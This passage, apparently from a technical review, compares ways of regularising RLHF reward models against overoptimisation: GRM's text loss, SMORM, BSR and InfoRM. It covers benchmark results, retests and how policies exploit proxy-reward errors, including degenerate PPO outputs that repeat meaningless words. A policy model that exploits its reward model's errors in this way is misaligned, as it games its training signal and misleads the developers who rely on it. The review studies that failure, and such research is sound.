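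Distortion probably doesn't fully explain GRM's advantage either. With 40,000 training pairs, ordinary fine-tuning overtook the frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, by 70.3 to 68.6, yet GRM's lead over ordinary fine-tuning grew from 6.8 points to 8.4. That lead should have shrunk if GRM only repaired the damage that freezing avoids.

### Two heads on one hidden state

GRM keeps the language-model head and puts a reward head beside it. Both read the same hidden states. The default reward head has a layer of 1,024 units, sets their negative values to zero, and combines the rest into one score. A simpler version uses a single vector u, like an ordinary reward model. The training loss is

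total loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

The default α is 0.01, or 0.001 with the single vector. Both losses adjust the backbone. The Bradley-Terry loss supplies one comparison per pair of answers, while the text loss measures how well the hidden state after each token predicts the next one. The text loss therefore penalises changes to the hidden states that help the scores but ruin text prediction. After training, a developer can discard the language-model head, so GRM needs no more compute to score answers than an ordinary reward model.

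The text loss can improve scores on unfamiliar answers even though it is computed only on the training data. In the small network, the output for x₂ was wrong because b₁ changed but b₂ did not. A penalty that keeps b₁ near 1 forces v up towards 2, which also corrects the output for x₂.

Yang and colleagues tried three text losses. One is the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1, where π is the policy defined by the language-model head. The other two, with y_w again the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, are

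DPO without a reference policy: −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] )

supervised fine-tuning: −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) )

The DPO loss needs a second copy of the original model in memory as the reference policy. Dropping this copy saves memory but makes the loss depend on answer length. A longer answer is less probable because it has more tokens, so the model learns mostly from pairs in which the preferred answer is longer.

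The supervised loss ignores the rejected answer. Its usual form is −log π(y_w|x), without GRM's σ and β. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens that each contribute 1, the usual loss is 100, while GRM's is log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10. Its gradient is also about a tenth as large, so β = 0.1 acts as a second weight on top of α. With α = 0.01, the text loss adds about 0.1 to the total, compared with about 0.69 from the Bradley-Terry loss at the start of training. With α = 0.1, it would add about 1.0, more than the Bradley-Terry loss.

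With 40,000 training pairs, the HHH-Alignment scores were 71.6 for DPO, 76.6 for DPO without a reference policy and 78.7 for supervised fine-tuning. With 400,000 pairs, all three scores were within 0.6 points. Yang and colleagues made the supervised loss their default because it took the least computation and gave the most consistent results. DPO may regularise the hidden states less because its loss can fall while the probabilities of both answers drop, which doesn't preserve the model's ability to write either one.

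### From an adversarial policy to a text loss

Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a game between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model r should fit the human comparisons while leaving such a policy little to gain:

minimise over r: Bradley-Terry loss + γ · (the highest value, over all π, of [ average of r under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ])

The coefficient γ weights the adversary's term in the reward model's loss. As in the derivation of DPO, the adversary's optimal policy is π_r = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. This policy achieves an objective value of β log Z, so the penalty on the reward model is γβ log Z, averaged over prompts.

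As it stands, this penalty could let training reduce the total loss without limit while the reward model learns nothing. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but lowers β log Z by 100. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues use a constraint from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), which requires the average reward of answers from a chosen source, called the calibration policy, to be zero.

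The next step uses the formula for the reward, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's answers makes the left side zero, which leaves

β log Z = −β · average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the calibration answers

Training doesn't change π_ref, so reducing the penalty makes the calibration answers more probable under π_r. If those answers are the preferred ones in the dataset, this is supervised fine-tuning on them.

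Yang and colleagues derive the DPO loss differently. They split the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts, weighted 1 − α and α, and rewrite the second part in terms of π_r, which gives the DPO loss. This is still the original reward loss in another notation, and it does not depend on the adversary. They suggest that this is why the supervised loss helps more than the DPO loss. They then let the weights of the two text losses vary freely and, in practice, use one loss at a time.

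### Where the derivation loosens

GRM's training never enforces the assumption that preferred answers have an average reward of zero. This turns out to be fairly harmless. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the calibration into the adversary's value instead, so that it measures improvement over the calibration policy. With preferred answers as the calibration, the penalty becomes

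γ · ( β log Z − average reward of the preferred answers )

Adding a constant to every score now changes both terms equally. The penalty measures how much higher a policy could score than the preferred answers under the reward model, so keeping it small is sensible.

The more serious gap comes from replacing π_r with the language-model head. The reward completely determines π_r in the derivation, whereas GRM's language-model head is a separate function that shares only hidden states with the reward head.

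Suppose answer C is a useless list that never appears in the training pairs. The reference policy writes it 1% of the time, and the reward model gives it a score of 2.5 and every other answer 0. With β = 0.1, the adversary can achieve a value of 2.04 by writing C almost every time. Lowering C's score to 0 would reduce that value to 0, so the theoretical objective pushes the score down even though no human comparison includes C.

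GRM's losses contain no such push. The supervised loss depends on the backbone and the language-model head, so for given hidden states it is the same whether the reward head scores C at 2.5 or −2.5. With a single-vector head, the text loss never changes u directly. If the training pairs don't differ along some direction of the hidden state, u keeps its random starting weight there, as happened with the ensemble members.

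Yang and colleagues made the replacement because calculating Z means summing or sampling over answers for every prompt, which is slow. They hope the shared hidden states carry over some of the benefit. The theory therefore gives a reason to try a supervised loss on preferred answers, but it doesn't prove that GRM's scores are harder to exploit.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses an actual adversary instead. Its method, PET, draws n answers from a fixed policy and selects the one that the reward model currently scores highest. It then lowers that answer's score relative to answers from a reference policy, while a Bradley-Terry term keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. This selection rule, best-of-n, is a convenient adversary because no other choice among the same n answers can score higher. If C is among the n answers and scores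 highest, PET lowers its score.

On Reddit summarisation, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Unlike GRM, it has to generate n answers for each training prompt.

### The same loss applied to the policy

Liu and colleagues add an imitation term to DPO, a supervised loss that comes from almost the same adversarial game as GRM's. This loss acts directly on the policy, which defines the implicit reward, so they don't need GRM's substitution.

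Under the convexity condition described earlier, they prove that the optimal policy for the reward model that solves this game is also the best policy against an adversarial reward model. The theorem could apply to a policy trained on GRM's scores, but only if GRM minimised its theoretical objective exactly and the policy used the same β and reference policy as the adversary. Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty in their PPO runs, so the theorem wouldn't cover those runs even if GRM had solved the game.

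The bound that Liu and colleagues prove also extends to new prompts if the training prompts cover them. For example, if no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in training, the bound grows at most tenfold.

The experiments used two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Adding the supervised loss to DPO kept the probability of preferred answers notably higher, as intended. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure came from only 150 prompts, so chance could explain either lead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

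The supervised loss is appropriate only when the preference data are fixed. If developers can keep collecting comparisons, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* reverses the sign of this loss, which pushes the policy away from the calibration answers. The policy then tries answers that might be very good, and people's judgements correct the reward model if those answers aren't.

### What the ablations separate

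GRM might help because predicting text preserves general features, because the preferred answers carry extra information, or because the loss has some of the effect of the adversarial objective that inspired it. Yang and colleagues tested several variants on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the results provide some evidence about these explanations.

| Reward model | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs |
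| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Extra term raising preferred answers' scores | 70.0 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| GRM, generic pretraining text | 74.5 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| GRM, preferred answers (default) | 78.7 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| GRM, usual supervised loss, α = 0.005 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| GRM, usual supervised loss, α = 0.001 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 |

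The generic text came from web pages, scientific papers and books, and doesn't show which answers people prefer. Training on it still produced half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, and nearly all of GRM's gain on MT-Bench. This favours the first explanation, because the derivation requires preferred answers and doesn't explain why web pages would help.

The other half of the gain could come from imitating preferred answers in particular, or just from training on text that resembles what the reward model will score. Applying the text loss to the rejected answers would help tell these apart. But the difference between 74.5 and 78.7 is only about nine comparisons and nearly disappears with 400,000 pairs, so there may be little to explain.

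Razin and colleagues used a graph problem to show that a model can judge solutions it can't generate. So if the text loss helps, it probably does so by keeping useful information in the hidden states rather than by making the model better at generating text.

The variant that directly raises preferred answers' scores adds −log σ(r(x, y_w)) to the reward loss. Yang and colleagues derived it by writing the adversarial objective in terms of the reward alone, dropping the computationally demanding Z term, and wrapping the rest in a log-sigmoid for stability. It barely helped, which they take as evidence for the two-head design. But it's a poor test of the adversarial idea, because Z was the part that represented the adversary. Without Z, adding 10 to every score would satisfy the extra term without changing any comparison.

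The weight on the text loss, α, strongly affects out-of-distribution scores. Yang and colleagues found that these scores were worse at α = 0 and α = 0.1 than at values in between. Setting α to 0 removes the text loss but keeps GRM's larger reward head, so the larger head can't account for the whole improvement over an ordinary reward model.

With the usual supervised loss, raising α from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the HHH-Alignment score by 8.3 points for models trained on 40,000 pairs, about as much as GRM's entire gain. The better value, 0.001, is a tenth of GRM's default, as the calculation with the 100-token answer would predict. Raising α also lowered accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, from 70.8 to 69.7, so a developer might be able to choose α without out-of-distribution data.

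*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-head reward model with a DPO text loss. Its argument, which doesn't involve an adversary, is that comparisons of whole answers give the hidden states too little supervision and that a loss on token probabilities supplies more. Across five preference datasets, the method raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 74.1% for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, and by 4.8 and 3.4 points for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models.

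They also trained on one dataset at a time and tested on related parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The average gains over ordinary training were 1.7 points for Phi-2 and 6.8 and 7.8 points for the Mistral models. The paper prints 8.35 for Phi-2, but that is the sum of the five gains, not their average. Most of the 7.8-point gain came from one training set, which improved the score by 32.8 points. The changes from the other four ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 3.0.

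Training a scorer to predict text as well as score it predates both methods. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. Adding a language-modelling loss made it better at picking solutions, which they attributed to a better understanding of the text. Even with this loss, the 6-billion-parameter version's results improved only up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem, then got worse, probably because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

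## How much does that regularisation reduce overoptimisation?

A reward model can rank unfamiliar answers well and still fail once a developer optimises a policy against it, so Yang and colleagues tested GRM both on benchmarks of labelled pairs and as the proxy for best-of-n and PPO. Later papers that repeated parts of both tests reported less favourable results.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

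The main comparison used Gemma 2B reward models and the Unified-Feedback dataset. With 400,000 training pairs, GRM reached 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, an ordinary reward model reached 73.4%, and an ensemble that averaged the scores of three ordinary models reached 76.8%. With 40,000 pairs, GRM fell about one point to 78.7%, the ordinary model about three points to 70.3%, and the ensemble between four and five points to 72.2%. The methods were closer together on MT-Bench, where the ensemble was slightly ahead of GRM with 400,000 pairs (73.7% to 73.4%).

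GRM's 3-point lead over the ensemble on HHH-Alignment is only about seven comparisons. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 pairs, so its results are less noisy. Yang and colleagues reported RewardBench results for both GRM's default reward head and the simpler single-vector head.

| Base model | Training pairs | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | GRM, default head | GRM, single vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
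| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

With Gemma 2B and 400,000 pairs, GRM and the ensemble are nearly tied. GRM still takes less compute, because an ensemble needs three reward models, and each 2-billion-parameter model took about 30 GPU-hours to train even on the smaller dataset.

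The 10-point gain for Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs is the most impressive result in the table, but more than half of it comes from reasoning, one of RewardBench's four categories. GRM with a single vector raised the reasoning score from 57.9 to 82.5, while its average gain across the other three categories was about 5 points. The reasoning score seems very sensitive to training details. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, also raised it, to 79.7, while a loss that demands wider score gaps for clearer preferences lowered it to 43.6.

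None of the methods did well on RewardBench's hard chat pairs. With or without the text loss, the Gemma 2B models scored the wrong answer higher on about 60% of them.

### Gold scores under best-of-n and PPO

For the optimisation tests, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter gold model on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on those pairs. The policy was always Gemma 2B, and they tested it on another 1,000 prompts from the same dataset.

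In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, GRM's gold score rose throughout. The gold scores of some other reward models levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 answers, although their proxy scores kept rising. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, gold scores started at zero and ended at about 1.5 for GRM and about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. If the gold model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1 means GRM's choice has a 73% chance of being preferred.

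The methods differed more under PPO. With the other reward models, the gold score kept falling as the proxy score rose, while with GRM both scores rose.

Some of the resulting policies had broken down completely. When a user asked how to get a kite into the air, the policy trained on the ensemble's lowest score began a sentence and then kept repeating the same two meaningless words. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model described what the user wanted to know and advised them to research it. The policies trained on GRM and on the ensemble's average score gave step-by-step instructions.

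The worst-case ensemble was one of the better alternatives under best-of-n. Best-of-n only required it to choose among answers written by the reference policy, which doesn't produce long strings of nonsense. PPO can make such strings common if all three ensemble members overrate them.

Yang and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty. This is a severe test, especially for ensembles, because the cautious ones in Coste and colleagues' experiments needed a small penalty to stop overoptimising. Yang and colleagues' results don't show how much of GRM's lead would remain if every method had such a penalty.

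A developer who noticed the gold score falling could also stop training. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A fairer comparison would therefore use the highest gold score each reward model's policy reaches, since the score at the end of an unrestrained run depends partly on the run's length.

The same caution applies to the win rates. GPT-4o compared a policy trained with GRM to one trained with the ordinary reward model on 100 prompts. When the reward models were based on Gemma 2B, GRM's policy won 68% of the comparisons and lost 27%. With Mistral 7B, it won 73% and lost 21%. These leads are too large to be chance, even with only 100 prompts. But the policy it beat had already deteriorated, so they don't show how much GRM's policy improved on the model it started from.

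### Flipped labels

Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with wrong labels on 25% of the training pairs. Overoptimisation got worse for most of the reward models. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 under both best-of-n and PPO, and didn't fall much afterwards.

A text loss could plausibly help when some labels are swapped. A swapped label makes the Bradley-Terry loss push the two scores in the wrong direction. It also makes the text loss train the model on the worse answer, but that answer is usually still a coherent reply to the prompt, so predicting it helps preserve the general features in the hidden states.

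Label smoothing did badly in these optimisation tests, even though it is meant to protect against unreliable labels. On RewardBench, it had raised the Mistral 7B model's accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1% with 40,000 pairs, a larger gain than the ensemble's. But when Yang and colleagues used it to train a Mistral 7B proxy on the correctly labelled pairs, the proxy's gold score dropped rapidly under both best-of-n and PPO, and label smoothing did worse than the other alternatives to GRM. A gain in benchmark accuracy, including GRM's, is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

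### A retest by the developers of a rival method

The prompts in all these optimisation tests came from the reward models' training dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, reran the tests and added a version with unfamiliar prompts. They used the same gold model, Gemma 2B policy and PPO settings, again with no KL penalty.

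On familiar prompts, they found that GRM was better than an ordinary reward model but did not prevent overoptimisation. Under PPO, both models' gold scores rose and then fell, though GRM's rose faster. Under best-of-n with Gemma 2B proxies, the ordinary model's gold score fell as n increased, while GRM's rose slowly and levelled off. In Yang and colleagues' version of both tests, GRM's gold score had kept rising.

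Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models with half the learning rate that Yang and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues also relabelled the training pairs with the gold model, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing. If Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset's original labels, their proxies were trained on labels that sometimes disagreed with the gold model, which would make overoptimisation more likely. Each group was also testing its own method against others, so it had less reason to look for the settings that would suit a competing method.

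To test unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on a different collection of 80,000 preference pairs, Skywork, and again took the prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma 2B, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. The researchers also combined an ordinary reward model with a separate model that predicts quality scores. They report that this combination did better than GRM under both methods but worse than the ordinary reward model alone under best-of-n, which implies that GRM also did worse than the ordinary model under best-of-n.

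PPO raises the gold score where best-of-n lowers it, which is odd because PPO usually exploits a proxy's errors more. Differences between training runs may partly explain this, and so may the labels. The Skywork pairs reflect different judgements from those the gold model learned, so a proxy could fit its own training data accurately and still select answers that the gold model scores low. The test changes both the prompts and the standard of quality, so it can't separate their effects.

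With Mistral 7B reward models, neither GRM nor the ordinary model clearly overoptimised on the unfamiliar prompts. Larger proxy reward models were also less prone to overoptimisation in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare policies after PPO, on 500 prompts. They didn't publish a direct comparison of GRM with the ordinary reward model, but their other results allow an estimate. With the smaller dataset, the policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method beat the ordinary model's policy by 75.7% to 23.8% and GRM's policy by 69.5% to 30.1%, which are log odds of 1.16 and 0.84. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 0.32 is the log odds of GRM's policy beating the ordinary model's, equivalent to a win rate of 58%. The same calculation for the larger dataset gives 57%. Yang and colleagues' own figures, leaving out ties, are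 72% and 78%.

The estimate is rough because GPT-4o's preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. It still suggests that GRM has a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the original test indicated.

### How sensitive GRM is to its text loss

Zhang and colleagues also argue that GRM is unstable because predicting text conflicts with scoring answers. They varied the weight on the text loss from 0.01 to 10 and measured accuracy on RewardBench. GRM's score ranged from about 45 to 65, and they report that it was always below the ordinary reward model's.

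This experiment provides little evidence about sensible settings, because three of the four weights tested were 0.1 or more, and Yang and colleagues had already found that 0.1 was too high. In GRM's formula, the reward loss has a weight of 1 − α, so α = 1 would remove the human comparisons from training. If Zhang and colleagues instead meant the ratio of the text loss to the reward loss, a value of 10 would give the comparisons only an eleventh of the total weight.

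The claim that GRM was always worse also conflicts with another result in the same paper. In its main comparison, with Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, the ordinary reward model scored 64.2% on RewardBench and GRM scored 66.8% or 69.5%, depending on the head. Yang and colleagues' experiments showed that GRM needs a well-chosen weight. But of the weights that Zhang and colleagues tried, only the lowest, GRM's default of 0.01, is within the range that Yang and colleagues found useful.

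### Predicting attribute scores instead of text

Their own method, SMORM (joint single and multi-objective reward model), also puts a second head on the reward model's hidden states. The second head predicts several scores for each answer, such as its helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The training loss is

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + squared error of the predicted attribute scores

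The attribute scores and the preference pairs may come from different prompts and answers. After training, a developer can use the ordinary reward head alone, which Zhang and colleagues found worked about as well as averaging the two heads.

Training on attribute scores adds information to the hidden states that a preference label leaves out. Suppose the preferred answers are usually both more correct and longer. A reward model can fit those pairs by representing only length. The second head has separate targets for correctness and verbosity, so its predictions would have a large error if the hidden states represented only length. The reward head could still learn to rely on length, because the attribute loss affects only the layers beneath it. GRM's text loss has the same limitation.

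In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SMORM's gold score rose steadily under PPO and best-of-n, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Its accuracy advantage was smaller. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, it scored 71.0% on RewardBench, compared with 69.5% for the better version of GRM. With Mistral 7B and 400,000 pairs, SMORM scored 79.8% and the better version of GRM scored 79.5%.

SMORM also had training data that GRM lacked. In most of the experiments, its second head was trained on either HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 answers scored by people, or UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 answers scored by GPT models. For the Gemma 2B test on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared among the preference pairs, so SMORM saw no additional text but still had the extra attribute scores. Those scores could account for the difference, so the results don't show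 that predicting attributes regularises hidden states better than predicting text does.

To explain why ordinary reward models fail, Zhang and colleagues tracked the five attributes during PPO. A policy trained with the ordinary model improved only in complexity and verbosity and got worse in the other three. A policy trained with SMORM improved in all five. But the attribute scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which uses the same hidden states as the reward that the SMORM policy was optimising. An error in those hidden states could raise both the reward and the attribute scores.

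They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an answer's average attribute score is at least

c · (preference score) − ε

where c and ε are constants. They take this to mean that a high preference score guarantees reasonable quality on the attributes. The guarantee depends on the size of ε, which they don't measure. If c = 0.5 and ε = 2, a preference score of 3 guarantees an average attribute score of only −0.5. The theorem also assumes that hidden states have a limited size, which means that both scores do too. Some inequality of this form then holds for any two heads, provided that ε is large enough.

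According to a second theorem, training both heads together gives more accurate scores than training either alone, because each set of labels adds information about the layers the heads share. This is a reason to use more labels when they are available. The theorem doesn't establish whether a text loss or an attribute loss makes better use of the same data.

### Results with other base models

Two later papers retrained GRM with newer language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma-2 2B, the successor to the model that Yang and colleagues tested. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added GRM's supervised text loss to reward models based on two Llama models. Both groups trained on Unified-Feedback and proposed methods of their own.

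| Base model | Training pairs | HHH-Alignment, ordinary | HHH-Alignment, GRM | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, GRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 68.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 40,000 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 400,000 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 400,000 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
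| Llama-3.1 8B | 400,000 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 77.4 |

GRM's gains are much smaller with Gemma-2 than with the original Gemma. On HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.3 points to the Gemma-2 model, while replacing Gemma with Gemma-2 without the text loss added 13.9 points. With Gemma-2, the ensemble scored slightly higher than GRM on RewardBench, with 77.8% to GRM's 77.3% on the smaller dataset and 78.2% to 77.7% on the larger.

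The text loss improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's results on both benchmarks but worsened the 3-billion-parameter model's results on both. It also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback itself, from 68.3% to 65.6%, so the harm extended to familiar data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method's effectiveness depends on the model, but an unsuitable weight on the text loss could produce the same pattern.

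Even the results for the original Gemma model have less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Duan and colleagues' figures for it mostly match Yang and colleagues' published figures. In their HHH-Alignment comparison, Zhang and colleagues also reuse the published figures for the ordinary model, but they report 75.1% instead of 78.7% for GRM with 40,000 pairs. That would reduce GRM's gain from 8.4 points to 4.8. The difference is about eight comparisons, so both figures are compatible with a moderate improvement.

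Wang and colleagues also tried using the language-model head to judge answers directly. The model reads the prompt and both answers, then predicts the letter of the better one. Trained on the same 400,000 pairs with no additional regularisation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.0% on RewardBench this way, compared with 77.4% for the reward model with a text loss. The smaller Llama model scored 78.8%, compared with 71.2%. Asking a language model to compare answers may therefore be a better way to use its existing abilities than keeping text prediction as a side task. However, each judgement needs a second answer for comparison, whereas GRM scores answers one at a time.

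### Length and formatting

RM-Bench, a newer benchmark, tests whether reward models can judge answers independently of their style. In its easy pairs, the better answer is detailed and the worse one is brief. In its hard pairs, the better answer is brief and the worse one is longer and more elaborately formatted.

Duan and colleagues found no benefit from GRM here, where with Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs it scored 57.1% overall and the ordinary reward model scored 57.3%. GRM did slightly better on the easy pairs (78.6% against 76.4%) and slightly worse on the hard ones (32.0% against 33.6%). Both models therefore scored the worse answer higher in about two-thirds of the hard pairs. This isn't surprising, since a text loss preserves information in the hidden states without training the reward head to ignore particular parts of it.

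Zhang and colleagues compared three publicly released GRM models with six other reward models on the same benchmark. The GRM models scored between 67.4% and 69.3%, and the others between 67.8% and 70.1%. The best GRM model has only 3 billion parameters but scored almost as high as NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model (69.5%). The models were trained on different data, so we can't isolate the effect of the text loss by comparing their scores.

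The 3-billion-parameter GRM model also had the highest score of all nine on the easy pairs, 89.9%, and the lowest on the hard ones, 44.0%. NVIDIA's model scored 81.0% and 56.1%. The two models' overall accuracy is nearly the same, but a policy trained against the GRM model could gain more reward by making its answers longer and adding formatting.

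## Which other constraints on hidden states have been tried?

The RM-Bench results suggest that training a reward model to predict text doesn't stop it from favouring long answers. Other researchers constrain the hidden states in different ways because they blame overoptimisation on different faults, such as scores that grow too large, irrelevant details, or a reward model that falls behind the changing policy.

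### Centring the scores

An ordinary reward model computes its score as r = u · h, which can also be written as

r = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ‖u‖ and ‖h‖ are the norms (lengths) of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. Tripling the norm of h therefore triples the score, even if h still points in the same direction. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, tripling both norms widens the gap from 1 to 3, which lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model has become more confident without learning anything about which answer is better.

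Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that widely varying hidden-state norms are the main cause of overoptimisation. They found that the norm of u stays close to its starting value of 1, so the growth in score gaps must come from the hidden states. In two 3-billion-parameter reward models, the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training, as did its variation across pairs.

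The norms seem to vary much less. For the reward model based on Qwen2.5, the plotted norms lie between about 174 and 186, and a 7% difference in norm changes a score by only 7%. If h has a norm of 180, a score of 3 requires a cosine of 0.017, and turning h by one more degree would double the score. So the direction of h probably matters more than its norm. The growing distance between hidden states is still a sign of overconfidence, but inflated norms may not be the cause.

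Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds one term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ · (average score of all answers in the batch)²

Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar term to fix the zero point of each ensemble member's scores, but applied it to each pair separately. With BSR, high scores on one prompt can offset low scores on another.

BSR doesn't directly limit extreme scores. It penalises the square of the batch's average score, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10, which average zero, incurs no penalty. When the average isn't zero, the penalty pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, which leaves the gap within each pair unchanged. BSR may still change the gaps indirectly, because all the scores depend on the same network. Hong and colleagues say the penalty pulls each score back in proportion to its own size, but that describes a penalty on the average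 of the squared scores.

Even so, BSR did well in tests. The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, which also served as the gold model. They tested them on all four combinations of familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. New answer models reduced accuracy more than new prompts did. An ordinary reward model ordered about 85% of pairs correctly when only the prompts were new, and 79% when the answer models were new too. (These percentages are converted from Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings.) The BSR models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four combinations. Dividing each score gap by the size of the two scores, which removes their scale entirely, did worse in every test.

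Hong and colleagues then used RLOO to optimise a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model. The gold score kept rising with BSR, but with the ordinary reward model it levelled off in the second half of training. It didn't collapse, so this was a fairly mild case of overoptimisation.

They also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the Skywork preference data and tested them on RM-Bench.

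| Weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A larger λ improved accuracy on hard pairs and reduced it on easy ones, so the reward model relied less on length and formatting but was no more accurate overall. The model with λ = 0 was another team's released checkpoint, which may differ in other ways, but the trend also holds among the three BSR models.

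A policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote answers 39% shorter than the policy trained with the ordinary model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%, so the shorter answers were no worse in quality. The paper reports this difference as a 7% gain, but it amounts to about five of the 805 questions. The experiments don't compare BSR with GRM or an ensemble.

### Filtering information through a bottleneck

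Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, blame details in the hidden state that have nothing to do with people's preferences. They make the reward model pay for every detail it keeps. An encoder converts each answer into a set of latent numbers, each with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The model draws a random value for each latent number and computes the score from those values. The training loss is

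loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · [ KL(latent of preferred answer ‖ N) + KL(latent of rejected answer ‖ N) ]

where N is a standard normal distribution. For a single latent number, the KL divergence is

½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

If m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer, the penalty is zero, but the latent number is pure noise. If m = 2 and s = 0.1 for some answer, the latent number is precise enough for the score to use reliably, but the penalty is 3.8 nats. Training therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. This design is called a variational information bottleneck.

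The bottleneck doesn't distinguish a good reason for a preference from a misleading clue. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, length helps predict the labels, so the training objective favours keeping it. Length might even be preserved better than correctness, since a single number can represent length while correctness depends on many details of the answer.

In a gold-and-proxy experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score kept rising during PPO with InfoRM, whether or not 25% of the labels were flipped, but eventually fell with the ordinary reward model. On human preference data, with GPT-4 as judge, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with a variance-penalised ensemble by 43.1% to 23.8% on helpfulness prompts and by 61.4% to 10.5% on Reddit summaries. InfoRM clearly beat WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models,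 on three of the four test sets, but the two were almost level on AlpacaFarm prompts, at 30.3% to 29.2%.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, using four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and all three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. InfoRM's policies won more often than they lost against every ensemble on all four test sets, by 9 to 53 percentage points.

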